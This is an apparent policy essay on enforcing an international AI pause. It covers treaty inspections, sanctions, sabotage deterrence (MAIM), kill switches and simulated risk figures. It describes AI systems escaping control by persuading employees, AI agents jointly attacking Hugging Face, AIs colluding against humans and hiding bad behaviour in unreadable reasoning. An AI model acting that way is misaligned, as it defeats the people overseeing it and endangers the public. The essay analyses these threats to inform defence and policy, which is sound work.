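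A pause would give members time to repair old systems, but they would have to be very thorough. Suppose critical software contains 1,000 serious flaws and frozen models find and fix 95 percent of them, leaving 50. If the project's AI has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, it has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one. If only five flaws remained, that chance would be 41 percent. This is why some researchers favour formal verification, a method of proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. A proof would still hold against a more capable attacker, as long as it covered the right properties and the hardware worked as assumed.

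The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence both for and against the pausing side's ability to defend itself. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible, so a defender might not know whom to respond to. But the agents did not keep control. A system that had prepared for months and was trying to survive would be harder to defend against.

Hendrycks and his coauthors reported in 2025 that some leading AI systems without safeguards against biological weapons already scored above expert level on many virology tests. The results don't show that an amateur could grow and release a virus, which is harder than answering questions. But the Aum Shinrikyo cult made and used the nerve agent sarin with limited expertise, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 in Tokyo in 1995. Unlike sarin, a contagious germ reproduces after its release, so even a small release can start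 a pandemic.

Better AI would help defenders design a vaccine, but people would still need to test, manufacture and distribute it. Suppose 100 people are infected, cases double every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days to reach the public. About 105 million people would have been infected by then. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, the number would be 3,200. These are simple calculations rather than forecasts, but they show why members could improve their biological defences a great deal without better AI, provided they stocked the equipment before an attack.

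Persuasion is different because people, unlike software, can't be patched. An AI trying to escape might need to persuade only one employee to connect a cable or one official to delay a shutdown. If it had a 5 percent chance of persuading each person it approached, and each decided independently, it would have a 92 percent chance of persuading at least one out of 50. If the action needed the consent of three particular officials, its chance of persuading all three would be about one in 8,000. Rules that require several people to approve a dangerous action would therefore protect defenders even if the attacker's AI were more persuasive than theirs. The protection would be weaker if the officials trusted one another's judgement or relied on the same false information.

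### When several advanced AIs face each other

Defenders often hope to combine many imperfect protections, so that an attack that gets through one will fail at the next. If an attacker must defeat four independent barriers and has a 40 percent chance at each, it succeeds only 2.6 percent of the time. The barriers help much less if the attacker can win by any one of several routes, since strong computer security, for example, does not stop a pathogen. With three independent routes and a 10 percent chance on each, an attacker that tried all of them would succeed 27 percent of the time.

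Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but generally couldn't break into an attacker's. A police AI would have to stay inside its own country and might have to wait for a crime before acting. A military AI could act abroad, but another state might treat that as an act of war. If a project's owners denied that their AI was dangerous, the pausing countries could spend days arguing about whether they had the authority to stop it. A rogue AI wouldn't be delayed by such arguments, but it couldn't get money, staff and official help openly, as defenders can. A pause treaty could settle some of these questions of authority in advance.

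*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if several groups have obedient AGIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding, building automated factories and inventing new weapons. Considerate owners would hesitate to order an attack, so the least scrupulous group would tend to move first. Alignment would not prevent the disaster, because the AGI would be doing what its owner wanted.

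One reader of the essay objected that its argument is inconsistent. If striking first works so well, a responsible group could also strike first and use its AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The author answered that this might be possible but bloody, and that decent people might put it off until somebody worse had acted. The author expects a handful of governments with such systems could survive for a while, as nuclear states have, but not indefinitely. Universal surveillance by cooperating AGIs might prevent new ones from appearing, but it would severely reduce privacy unless someone finds a technical way to protect it.

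In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether one advanced AI can neutralise another project. After a 24-month pause by both countries, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to reach an AI better than the top human experts can end the danger from its rival, for example through some defensive intervention. It is 79 percent if the first country can't do this and the rival keeps going until it finishes too. The model includes no mechanism for such an intervention. Without that kind of intervention, the pausing side can make its own AI safer by developing it carefully, but the other project remains as dangerous as before.

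### What a race would add

A race would give defenders newer models, more experience with advanced systems, and a better chance of matching a rogue AI. Researchers would also have seen how AI misbehaved at each level of capability. These advantages support the claim that defenders would be stronger without a pause. The fifth premise also assumes that the stronger systems would be on the defenders' side.

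Every developer in a race would be building an AI that could itself go rogue. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of losing control. A lone project that was certain to reach AGI would then produce a rogue AI 30 percent of the time. If this AI had a 90 percent chance of beating frozen defenders, the risk of disaster would be 27 percent. With five developers racing and failing independently, the chance of at least one rogue AI would be

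1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 percent.

Even if several rogue AIs were no more dangerous than one, the race would be safer only if better defenders cut a rogue AI's chance of winning from 90 percent to less than 32 percent. If the lone project had only a 50 percent chance of reaching AGI, the defenders would have to cut a rogue AI's chance of winning to less than 16 percent.

The hopeful case for a race is that the systems fail independently, because some aligned ones would almost always remain. But developers use similar methods, so their systems might fail together. At the extreme, all five would be safe or all five would be rogue. The chance of a rogue AI would then be only 30 percent, but if it happened, people would have no aligned AI of equal strength. The systems might also cooperate against humans. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack in July, which suggests that many AIs will not necessarily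 police one another.

Competition could also make the defenders' AI harder to trust. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a fictional company, Elaris Labs, that tries having its AI reason in a more efficient form that humans can't read. Elaris finds that this makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it keeps the readable method. A rival quickly deploys an enhanced model, while executives debate whether to give engineers more time to fix problems or put being first to market ahead of that. Actual races have created similar pressure.

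Defence might also require much more capable AI than attack does. If so, a race would pass through a period in which AI could cause a global disaster and nobody had adequate defences. The lone project could still reach that level of capability during a pause, but fewer projects could do so, and people would have longer to prepare without advanced AI.

### Proposals for defensive AI

Some researchers would build AI specifically for defence. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, describes one such plan. Non-profit laboratories independent of governments would work together to defend democracy and human rights and to protect people against rogue AIs. Having several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure and keep one government or company from gaining too much power. The laboratories would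 operate under strong international and democratic oversight. Bengio presents the network as a "plan B" in case efforts to prevent dangerous AI fail.

The full version, *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, uses "rogue AI" broadly enough to include a system that carries out harmful orders from its owners. A defensive network would therefore have to deal with hostile people as well as uncontrolled machines. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists the dangers as destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Reducing either of the first two can worsen the other. Giving defensive AI to everyone limits the power of its owners but may also arm attackers, while restricting it to a few people makes it harder for attackers to get but concentrates power.

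The network would also be hard to reconcile with a full halt. If its laboratories obeyed the same limits as everyone else, they could organise the defenders but not give them better models. If they were allowed to exceed the limits, they would need the most protected computers in the world, and each would be a target for theft or seizure. Other countries would also have to trust that "defensive" research was not a cover for a lone project. The case for an exemption is stronger for narrow systems, such as those that find software flaws or design vaccines, though either kind could also help an attacker.

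Defensive accelerationism is the broader view that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. These include secure software, early detection of disease, air filtration and vaccines, many of which need no frontier AI. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly recommends building resilience through firms, infrastructure and local government as well as national policy. Its models are civil defence and the preparations for terrorism that followed the attacks of September 2001. Finke includes such resilience, along with safety research, in the "preparedness" that might justify relaxing a pause.

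The doubters don't necessarily oppose these measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want societies to spread technologies that favour defence but restrict those that favour catastrophic attacks. They compare a complete AI defence with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American programme to intercept nuclear missiles. It never produced an impermeable shield, despite heavy spending. Their warning matters most for biological weapons, because a defence that stopped nine attacks out of ten could still allow a global disaster.

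A reader of Bengio's *How Rogue AIs May Arise* pointed out that even if alignment were solved, and people knew how to build a safe superintelligence, they would not necessarily know how to stop others from building an unsafe one. Defensive AI would have to detect dangerous projects or withstand whatever they produced, and its owners would need permission to use it in time.

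## What other countries can do once they discover the project

Finding a lone project doesn't stop it. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. With AI, judging how much a violation matters may be the hardest part, because inspectors can find a building full of undeclared chips and still not know whether its owners are a month or ten years from AGI.

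Other governments have six broad options, which they can combine. The times below are rough and assume some planning beforehand.

| Response | How soon it could work | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the project | At once | Confidence in the owners, or in nuclear deterrence | The AGI escapes, or its owners dominate everyone else |
| Negotiate | Days to months | Something to offer or to threaten | The owners keep training while they talk |
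| Impose sanctions | Months to years | Help from the target's main trading partners | The project finishes first |
| Restart development | Months | Training chips, staff and a remaining lead | Two unsafe projects replace one |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Spies, hackers or insiders | The project recovers and hides better |
| Use force | Hours to weeks | Known sites and weapons that can reach them | Missed sites, retaliation or war |

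### Accepting it

A government might decide to tolerate the project. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could let a rival build AGI and still deter an invasion. But Fearon also thinks AGI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands and undermine social cohesion. A nuclear arsenal is little use against either, and it would not deter a rogue AI, which would have no cities to retaliate against.

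Accepting the project makes most sense while it is small and far from AGI. If other countries leave it alone for a few months, their spies may learn who supplies it and whether it has other sites, but these countries risk misjudging how much time they have. A country with no nuclear weapons, few chips and no powerful ally may have no choice but to accept the project.

### Questions, inspections and withdrawal

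Under MIRI's draft, a member that suspects another can demand an explanation. The suspect must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unconvincing, the executive council can call a challenge inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council decided quickly, inspectors could be inside a suspect building about a week after the first complaint. A country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

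But the council can call an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. A superpower could still refuse to admit inspectors, though other countries would then have good reason to suspect a violation.

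Once inspectors have proved a violation, both sides may prefer to return to the pause. Under Gan's baseline payoffs, giving up the project is worth 1.5 to the cheater if the honest country's threat to restart its own AI development is believable. If it isn't, the cheater would want at least 0.7 in compensation. The honest country could provide that and still gain, because a restored pause would raise its payoff from 0.6 to 2.5, but compensating one cheater would encourage others to cheat. A government in Gan's game can't stop a secret programme once it has started one, so the game doesn't allow this bargain.

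The owners might also negotiate just to gain time. If they needed eight more months, three months of talks would give them more than a third of that time. Other governments could insist that the chips stay off during talks, with inspectors there to check. MIRI's draft already requires owners to power down any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, as the allies' staffs did even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Governments with that much contact could clear up an ambiguous finding quickly, and one hidden site would not necessarily end the agreement.

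A government that others had caught might announce that it was leaving. MIRI's proposed treaty would require 12 months' notice and impose a much harsher condition than most treaties do. The departing country would have to hand over all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. After it left, the treaty would still allow other countries to attack any project aimed at superintelligence. A country that ignored the procedure and kept its chips would plainly be in breach.

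### Sanctions

MIRI's draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the measures to try before force, except in an emergency. Governments can announce these measures in days, but the damage builds up over months or years. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after several rounds of UN sanctions, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

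In Gan's baseline, a penalty that is certain to be imposed would have to reduce the cheater's payoff by 0.7, about a fifth of the value of an unanswered breakout, to make cheating unattractive. A large trading bloc could plausibly impose a penalty of that size, but a government that expects its AGI to bring lasting dominance may assume that nobody could enforce sanctions against it afterwards.

Cutting off new chips would probably be more effective than general economic sanctions. Under Gan's equations, a small project whose stock of chips can't grow would take more than 20 years to finish instead of about four. A cutoff wouldn't help against a project that already has enough chips to finish. MIRI considers the drastic alternative of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions time to work,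 but everyone would lose the AI services they use now. MIRI thinks tracking chips and being willing to enforce the rules would be enough.

### When a threat to restart is believable

A threat to restart development deters a cheater only if the country would really carry it out. In Gan's game, it would do so if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the share of strategic control that a country wins back by racing, multiplied by its chance of surviving the race. On the right are the extra cost of development and the extra danger to everything else the country values. The baseline values give

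0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2 on the left, and 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 on the right.

A government with these values restarts when it catches a cheater. But at the 80 percent risk of a race in Gan's simulation, the left side falls to 0.2 × ½ × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone, so the government would rather keep waiting. The threat to restart is therefore believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Before then, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheater loses nothing by being caught.

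The threat to restart can also fail at lower risks. If a lone project carries a 20 percent risk, as in the baseline, restarting is worthwhile under the formula only if a race carries a risk below about 53 percent. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because the governments that fear AI most are the most likely to want one, and a cheater has the least reason to believe they would restart.

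Other countries can still benefit from the cheater's uncertainty. With the baseline payoffs, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance that inspectors find the programme in time, multiplied by the chance that the other side then restarts training, is at least 32 percent. If discovery were certain, a one-in-three chance of a restart would be enough. If inspectors had only an even chance of finding the programme, the cheater would have to think a restart at least 64 percent likely. A government could make a restart more likely by passing a law that automatically reopens training after a confirmed breach, but this would also make it harder to reconsider if the inspectors had made a mistake.

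Restarting also leaves the lone project running. A rival government that wants to be ahead may give up when it sees the leader restart, but a company or criminal group that just wants a powerful AI may not care who is ahead.

### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other countries could try to disable the project instead of racing it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state's bid for dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project before it finishes. A state that understands this has little reason to start. This kind of deterrence doesn't require a treaty, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

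The attacks they describe escalate, starting with spying. They say one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most AI companies. Hackers or blackmailed insiders could then corrupt the training data, tamper with the weights or make chips fail more often. Because training is unpredictable even without interference, the developers might blame the poor results on bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

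Sabotage usually delays a project instead of ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Suppose attackers try to sabotage an AI project every four months, half their attempts succeed, and each success sets the project back three months. A project that needed 12 months would then need about 19. The attacks would stop progress only if each success undid eight months of work, which would be difficult if the owners kept backup copies of the model offline.

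Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because a developer who blames a faulty chip learns nothing about what will happen if the project continues. The attackers have to reveal enough to make the developer fear them, which also helps the developer find the leak.

### Red lines, bunkers and false alarms

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI improves gradually, and no particular training run marks the point where a commercial product becomes a bid for dominance. A government that drew its red line early would be threatening ordinary business, but if it drew the line late, the rival might already have crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another what would provoke each kind of attack, and to open their data centres enough to show which ones only serve customers.

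A pause would set clearer red lines, because any training above the agreed limit would be a breach. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and that states will break a treaty that is not backed by a threat of force. But a treaty can include inspections and a threat of sabotage, so their objection applies mainly to a pause without enforcement.

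Owners could also try to protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still get in. This is a good answer for the world's largest data centres, but a much weaker one for a lone project during a pause, which might have only 10,000 chips using 10 megawatts. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller underground site is easier to cool. Splitting the project across several sites would protect it further. If attackers had an independent 80 percent chance of finding and disabling each of five sites, they would disable all five only 33 percent of the time.

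A false alarm could lead to an attack on a country that had done nothing wrong. Suppose 5 percent of suspicious sites contain a forbidden project, and an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the others. Only 32 percent of the flagged sites would contain a project. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged a site, the probability would rise to 81 percent, which is a strong argument for inspecting before attacking. Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks most of the danger of miscalculation lies in the long period of uncertainty before AGI. A pause would deliberately extend that period, so countries would need much better information during a pause than during a race.

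One option is to let AI systems do the inspecting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was building a forbidden model. A human inspector might remember and pass on commercial or military secrets. The countries would first have to agree on an AI that neither could tamper with, and they would be relying on it to report honestly about other AI.

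Deterrence also works only on owners who fear the threat. A government with cities and power stations to protect probably would, but a cult or a group convinced that its AI is harmless may not. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their theory covers only rational actors, and would rely on chip controls to keep everyone else from building such systems. In most cases, the police could raid a small group if its government were willing to send them.

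Several states could also jointly hold the threat to disable the project, for example through the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. This would make it harder for a cheater to protect itself by bribing or intimidating one rival. If three countries each had an independent 60 percent chance of being able to disable the project, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one could. But if each also had an independent 5 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 14 percent a year. Requiring two countries to agree would cut that to under 1 percent, but it would also lower the chance of being able to stop a real project to 65 percent.

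### Force

MIRI's draft treaty would give members a right to attack. If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, a member may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change the regime, and it must stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

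The draft bases such action on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so many governments would dispute that it permits a strike on a data centre. A non-member would not have promised not to retaliate, and a superpower that had promised might retaliate anyway if attacked. The executive council is supposed to review each action afterwards, but it has only two members and decides by consensus, so the attacker could block any finding against itself.

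Military strikes can work within hours if commanders know the targets. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow nine days after Israel began striking Iran. A comparable attack on a large data centre might destroy years of investment in one night, but it would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or erase what the researchers had learned.

A country acting on bad intelligence can bomb the wrong target. MIRI cites Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for protective action. But Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes by then, so the operation also illustrates this risk.

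A government's decision to attack a nuclear power would depend heavily on how dangerous it thought the project was. Suppose it saw a 50 percent chance that the project would cause an AI catastrophe, a 70 percent chance that a strike would prevent it, and a 10 percent chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. Striking would reduce the risk from AI by 35 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile unless nuclear war was more than 3.5 times as bad as the AI catastrophe. If the government put the risk from the project at 5 percent, the reduction would be only 3.5 points, and striking would be worthwhile only if nuclear war was at most about a third as bad. The target presumably believes its own AI is safe, so it would see the attack as unprovoked.

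Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce this danger by using cyberattacks first and building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Remote sites would save lives, but a government would still care about foreign missiles landing on its territory.

### Data centres that a rival can switch off

Plan A tries to provide a way to destroy computing power without starting a war. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they had when they signed it. Gan's rule is that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a hundredfold increase would make research ten times faster, and a year's work would take about five weeks. If the deal does break down, Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it was signed, which would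 return everyone to roughly their original level of compute.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways of arranging this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or they could build the centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Mongolia borders China, and Canada borders the United States, so each power could reach its rival's machines without attacking its rival's territory. MIRI lists both measures as optional for countries worried about withdrawal. It also suggests chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

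A kill switch in a data centre could work almost instantly, but the centre's owner must be unable to remove it and outsiders must be unable to trigger it. As companies and hospitals came to depend on these data centres, a government could also threaten to switch the centres off in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Sites in third countries would be slower to disable but harder to hack. The host countries would have to accept that a foreign power might destroy some of their most expensive buildings.

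Neither method affects hidden chips. In Plan A, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029. If legitimate compute grew tenfold under the deal, that share would fall to about 0.025 percent. Destroying all the new data centres would raise it to 0.25 percent again. Reversibility therefore protects well against an open race after the deal collapses, but it reduces the advantage that honest countries would have over a secret project.

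A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considers what would happen if researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew about it. Each could then run the system in secret. The reader thinks the deal would survive only if both governments feared misaligned AI so much that they wouldn't run the system even though the other might. That would take much stronger fear than signing the deal did, and kill switches on declared data centres wouldn't remove the need for it.

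### When the AGI is almost ready

Governments might discover the project only when its owners are about to start using a finished AGI. Sanctions would then be too slow, and so would restarting their own AI development. Writers on AI policy call this the rival AI deployment problem. Other countries can accept the deployment, attack to prevent it, or reach an agreement with the owners before it happens.

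An agreement could require outside testing, forbid military use and share the economic benefits. The owners might accept if they feared an attack. Suppose they thought an attack had a 60 percent chance of destroying the AGI. If they refused to negotiate, they would have only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so an agreement that guaranteed them half the benefits would be better for them, even ignoring the damage from a war.

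Once the owners started using the AGI, they might become too powerful for anyone to hold them to their promises. Other countries would therefore want safeguards in place before then, such as inspectors at the site and an off-switch under foreign control. They might even demand copies of the AGI so that nobody had a monopoly. But if its builders had failed to align it, several governments would then be running a dangerous system instead of just one.

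## Whether a failed pause is worse than no pause

A government deciding whether to join a pause must weigh the good it would do if it held against the harm it would do if it broke. Some critics think a broken pause would be worse than an open race, because the countries that complied would have given the lead to whoever cared least about safety. Whether this is a good reason not to join depends on how dangerous a race and a broken pause would each be, and on how likely the pause is to break.

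### The break-even point

Let r be the risk of catastrophe if everyone races, s the risk if a pause holds, and f the risk if it fails. If the chance of failure is q, the pause carries an expected risk of

(1 − q)s + qf.

When f is above r, this is lower than the risk of a race if

q < (r − s) ÷ (f − s).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the highest chance of failure at which a pause is no more dangerous than a race. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month pause that both countries keep carries a 7 percent risk. A race carries 80 percent in a more dangerous version of the simulation and 28 percent in a milder one. Nobody has a good figure for f. If it is 95 percent, which is purely an assumption, the two break-even points are

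(0.80 − 0.07) ÷ (0.95 − 0.07) = 83 percent and

(0.28 − 0.07) ÷ (0.95 − 0.07) = 24 percent.

Somebody who expects a race to end in disaster should therefore accept a pause that will probably fail, while somebody who thinks a race is fairly safe should want a pause that is at least three-quarters likely to hold. The second result is somewhat biased against the pause, because it uses the 7 percent risk from the more dangerous version of the simulation. If every danger shrank in proportion, the same pause would carry a risk of about 1.4 percent in the milder version, and it would break even with a 28 percent chance of holding.

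The table keeps s at 7 percent and varies the other two risks.

| Risk of a race, r | Break-even if f = 95% | If f = 60% | If f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | Pause always safer | Pause always safer |
| 50% | 49% | 81% | Pause always safer |
| 28% | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |

If a failed pause is less dangerous than the race (f is below r), attempting the pause is safer however likely it is to fail. This could happen if researchers learned a lot about safety before the pause failed, or if the defector had so few chips that others had time to stop it. A single project might also be less dangerous than five companies racing one another. But f would be above r if the defector were much more reckless than the racers would have been, or if everyone else had only old models to defend themselves with.

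### Simulated pauses

Gan simulates the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. One version assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. In the other version, both programmes run until they finish.

| Scenario | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to the end |
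|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and uses all its compute to serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These figures are scenario results, not forecasts. The 80 percent figure, for example, comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development by one country carries a 75 percent risk.

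The one-sided pause, in which the leader stops for a year while the follower carries on, is close to what critics fear. Yet its risk is 29 percent, compared with 80 percent for a race. If both countries pause for a year and then race at full speed, the risk is 27 percent. So in this simulation the risk after a failed pause (f) is well below the risk of a race (r), provided that the leader restarts within about 12 months, before the follower overtakes it.

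The benefit comes mostly from safety research. A leader that stopped development but gave all its compute to customers would cut the risk only from 80 to 71 percent. This partly supports the critics, because a pause that also delayed safety research would achieve little.

A lone project that no one responds to would be more dangerous. Gan doesn't simulate one directly, but in one of his cases the leader does just enough capability research to stay ahead, and both countries take almost four years to finish. The risk is 67 percent, still below 80 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the follower. However, Gan assumes that the follower does safety research at half the leader's normal rate, and the builders of an unrestricted AGI might do none. An f of 95 percent is possible, but only if the defector is more reckless than the one in the simulation.

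If the first finisher can't protect everyone, a 24-month pause by both countries would still be worth trying, because it carries a 79 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for a race. Even if a failed pause made catastrophe certain, trying one would be worthwhile unless its chance of failing exceeded about 95 percent. But the pause could lower the risk by at most 20 percentage points.

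Safer work by the follower would help more in this version. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader normally does, the risk after a one-sided pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent. If it kept its own slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk would fall to 47 percent. The leader would therefore have good reason to share its safety research, even with a country that had refused to pause.

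A pause of a given length also helps less if AI develops more slowly. When Gan lengthens the full-speed period from 18 months to 36, the risk is 87 percent in a race and 26 percent, instead of 7 percent, with a 24-month pause by both countries.

### Slowdowns that make things worse

A slowdown in one country can raise the risk for the whole world. Gan considers a rule that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. With no rival, the rule cuts the risk posed by the leader's development from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Another rule, which makes the leader's researchers work with AI models that are several months old, cuts the leader's own risk to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent.

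Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when its systems are most capable. The follower then almost catches up, and two very dangerous programmes run at the same time. Under the risk ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent.

A slowdown spread over the whole period works much better. If the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety from the beginning, the global risk is 41 percent. The leader can also lower the risk without slowing down, by taking compute from its customers to raise its safety share to 25 percent. The global risk is then 57 percent.

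These results support the critics' point that a government that calculates only the danger from its own companies can choose a rule that looks cautious but makes a catastrophe more likely. This problem arises only when a country slows down late while a close rival continues, so it is a much weaker objection to a pause that both countries begin early.

### The case that a pause would backfire

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model, critics made most of the case that a failed pause is worse than no pause. They argued that governments would not adopt the pause supporters had in mind. They said a real one would probably leave out some countries and let chips keep improving, and politicians would decide when to end it.

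The critics expected such a pause to move AI research towards less careful people. Researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries without a pause or work remotely for employers there. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, while legal ones would look for loopholes, for example by keeping models under the legal limit on parameters but using those parameters more efficiently. Safety researchers would have to wait for officials to decide whether their work might also make AI more capable.

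Progress outside the agreement would also limit how long the pause could last. As other countries caught up, members would face growing pressure to lift it quickly, even though a gradual restart would be safer because unused chips would have piled up. Members might also go to war with a country that was about to overtake them.

Critics argued that safety research would stall during a pause, and pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on then, and the critics think the theoretical work from those years achieved very little. The comparison is weak now because researchers would have far more capable models to test during a pause.

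Another worry is that a pause might never end. One critic estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close every reactor. An AI pause could go the same way if developers had to prove that a new system was safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions.

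Sustaining such a pause for decades might require a police state. One estimate of the human brain's computing power suggests that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban on all training at the same level. Critics argue that if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would bring the price back down. Governments would then have to monitor small computers and private research everywhere. Countries would still be tempted by the wealth AI could bring, much as some are tempted to become tax havens.

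The price argument depends on chips improving at the usual rate even while governments suppress the industry that makes them. A pause that covered chip factories would slow that improvement, though it would do less to slow progress in algorithms. The critic also accepts that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and would support drastic measures if a catastrophe were clearly imminent.

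The break-even formula can include the danger of lasting tyranny. Suppose a pause has a 10 percent chance of leading to it, and that it is half as bad as an AI catastrophe. This adds 5 percentage points to the pause's expected harm. The break-even point then falls from 83 to 77 percent if a race carries an 80 percent risk, and from 24 to 18 percent if it carries a 28 percent risk. The possibility of tyranny therefore matters most to people who already think a race is fairly safe. They would also put more weight on the medicines and economic growth that a long pause would delay, which the formula leaves out.

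Recent opponents have focused on national security. The Washington Free Beacon attacks a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. It argues that the ban would let other countries overtake American companies, and that "unilateral disarmament does not work". It also says that a pause comes too late because hackers already have capable models that anyone can download, and that no government would give up its best cyber defences on the promise that others would punish an attacker.

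The first objection is a good argument against a long American halt without China, but a much weaker one against an agreement that both countries keep. The second objection is right that a pause can't recall models that have already spread, but a pause would leave existing systems in use, so governments would keep their present cyber defences.

Semafor reports that other opponents, who support faster AI development, have criticised Plan A and dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for a pause doesn't require that outcome to be inevitable. But if the risk of a race were only 10 percent and f were 95 percent, a pause would have to be at least 97 percent likely to hold.

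### The replies

MIRI partly agrees. It accepts that if only some countries join a pause, the most careful ones will slow down while reckless ones race ahead, which makes a takeover, extinction or war more likely. It also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough.

The proposed treaty is meant to make failure less likely and a failed pause less dangerous. Besides controlling chips and punishing defectors, members could change the rules as algorithms improved. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the executive council objected. Updating the rules this way helps with the loopholes that worried critics in 2023, but the plan depends on the United States and China both joining.

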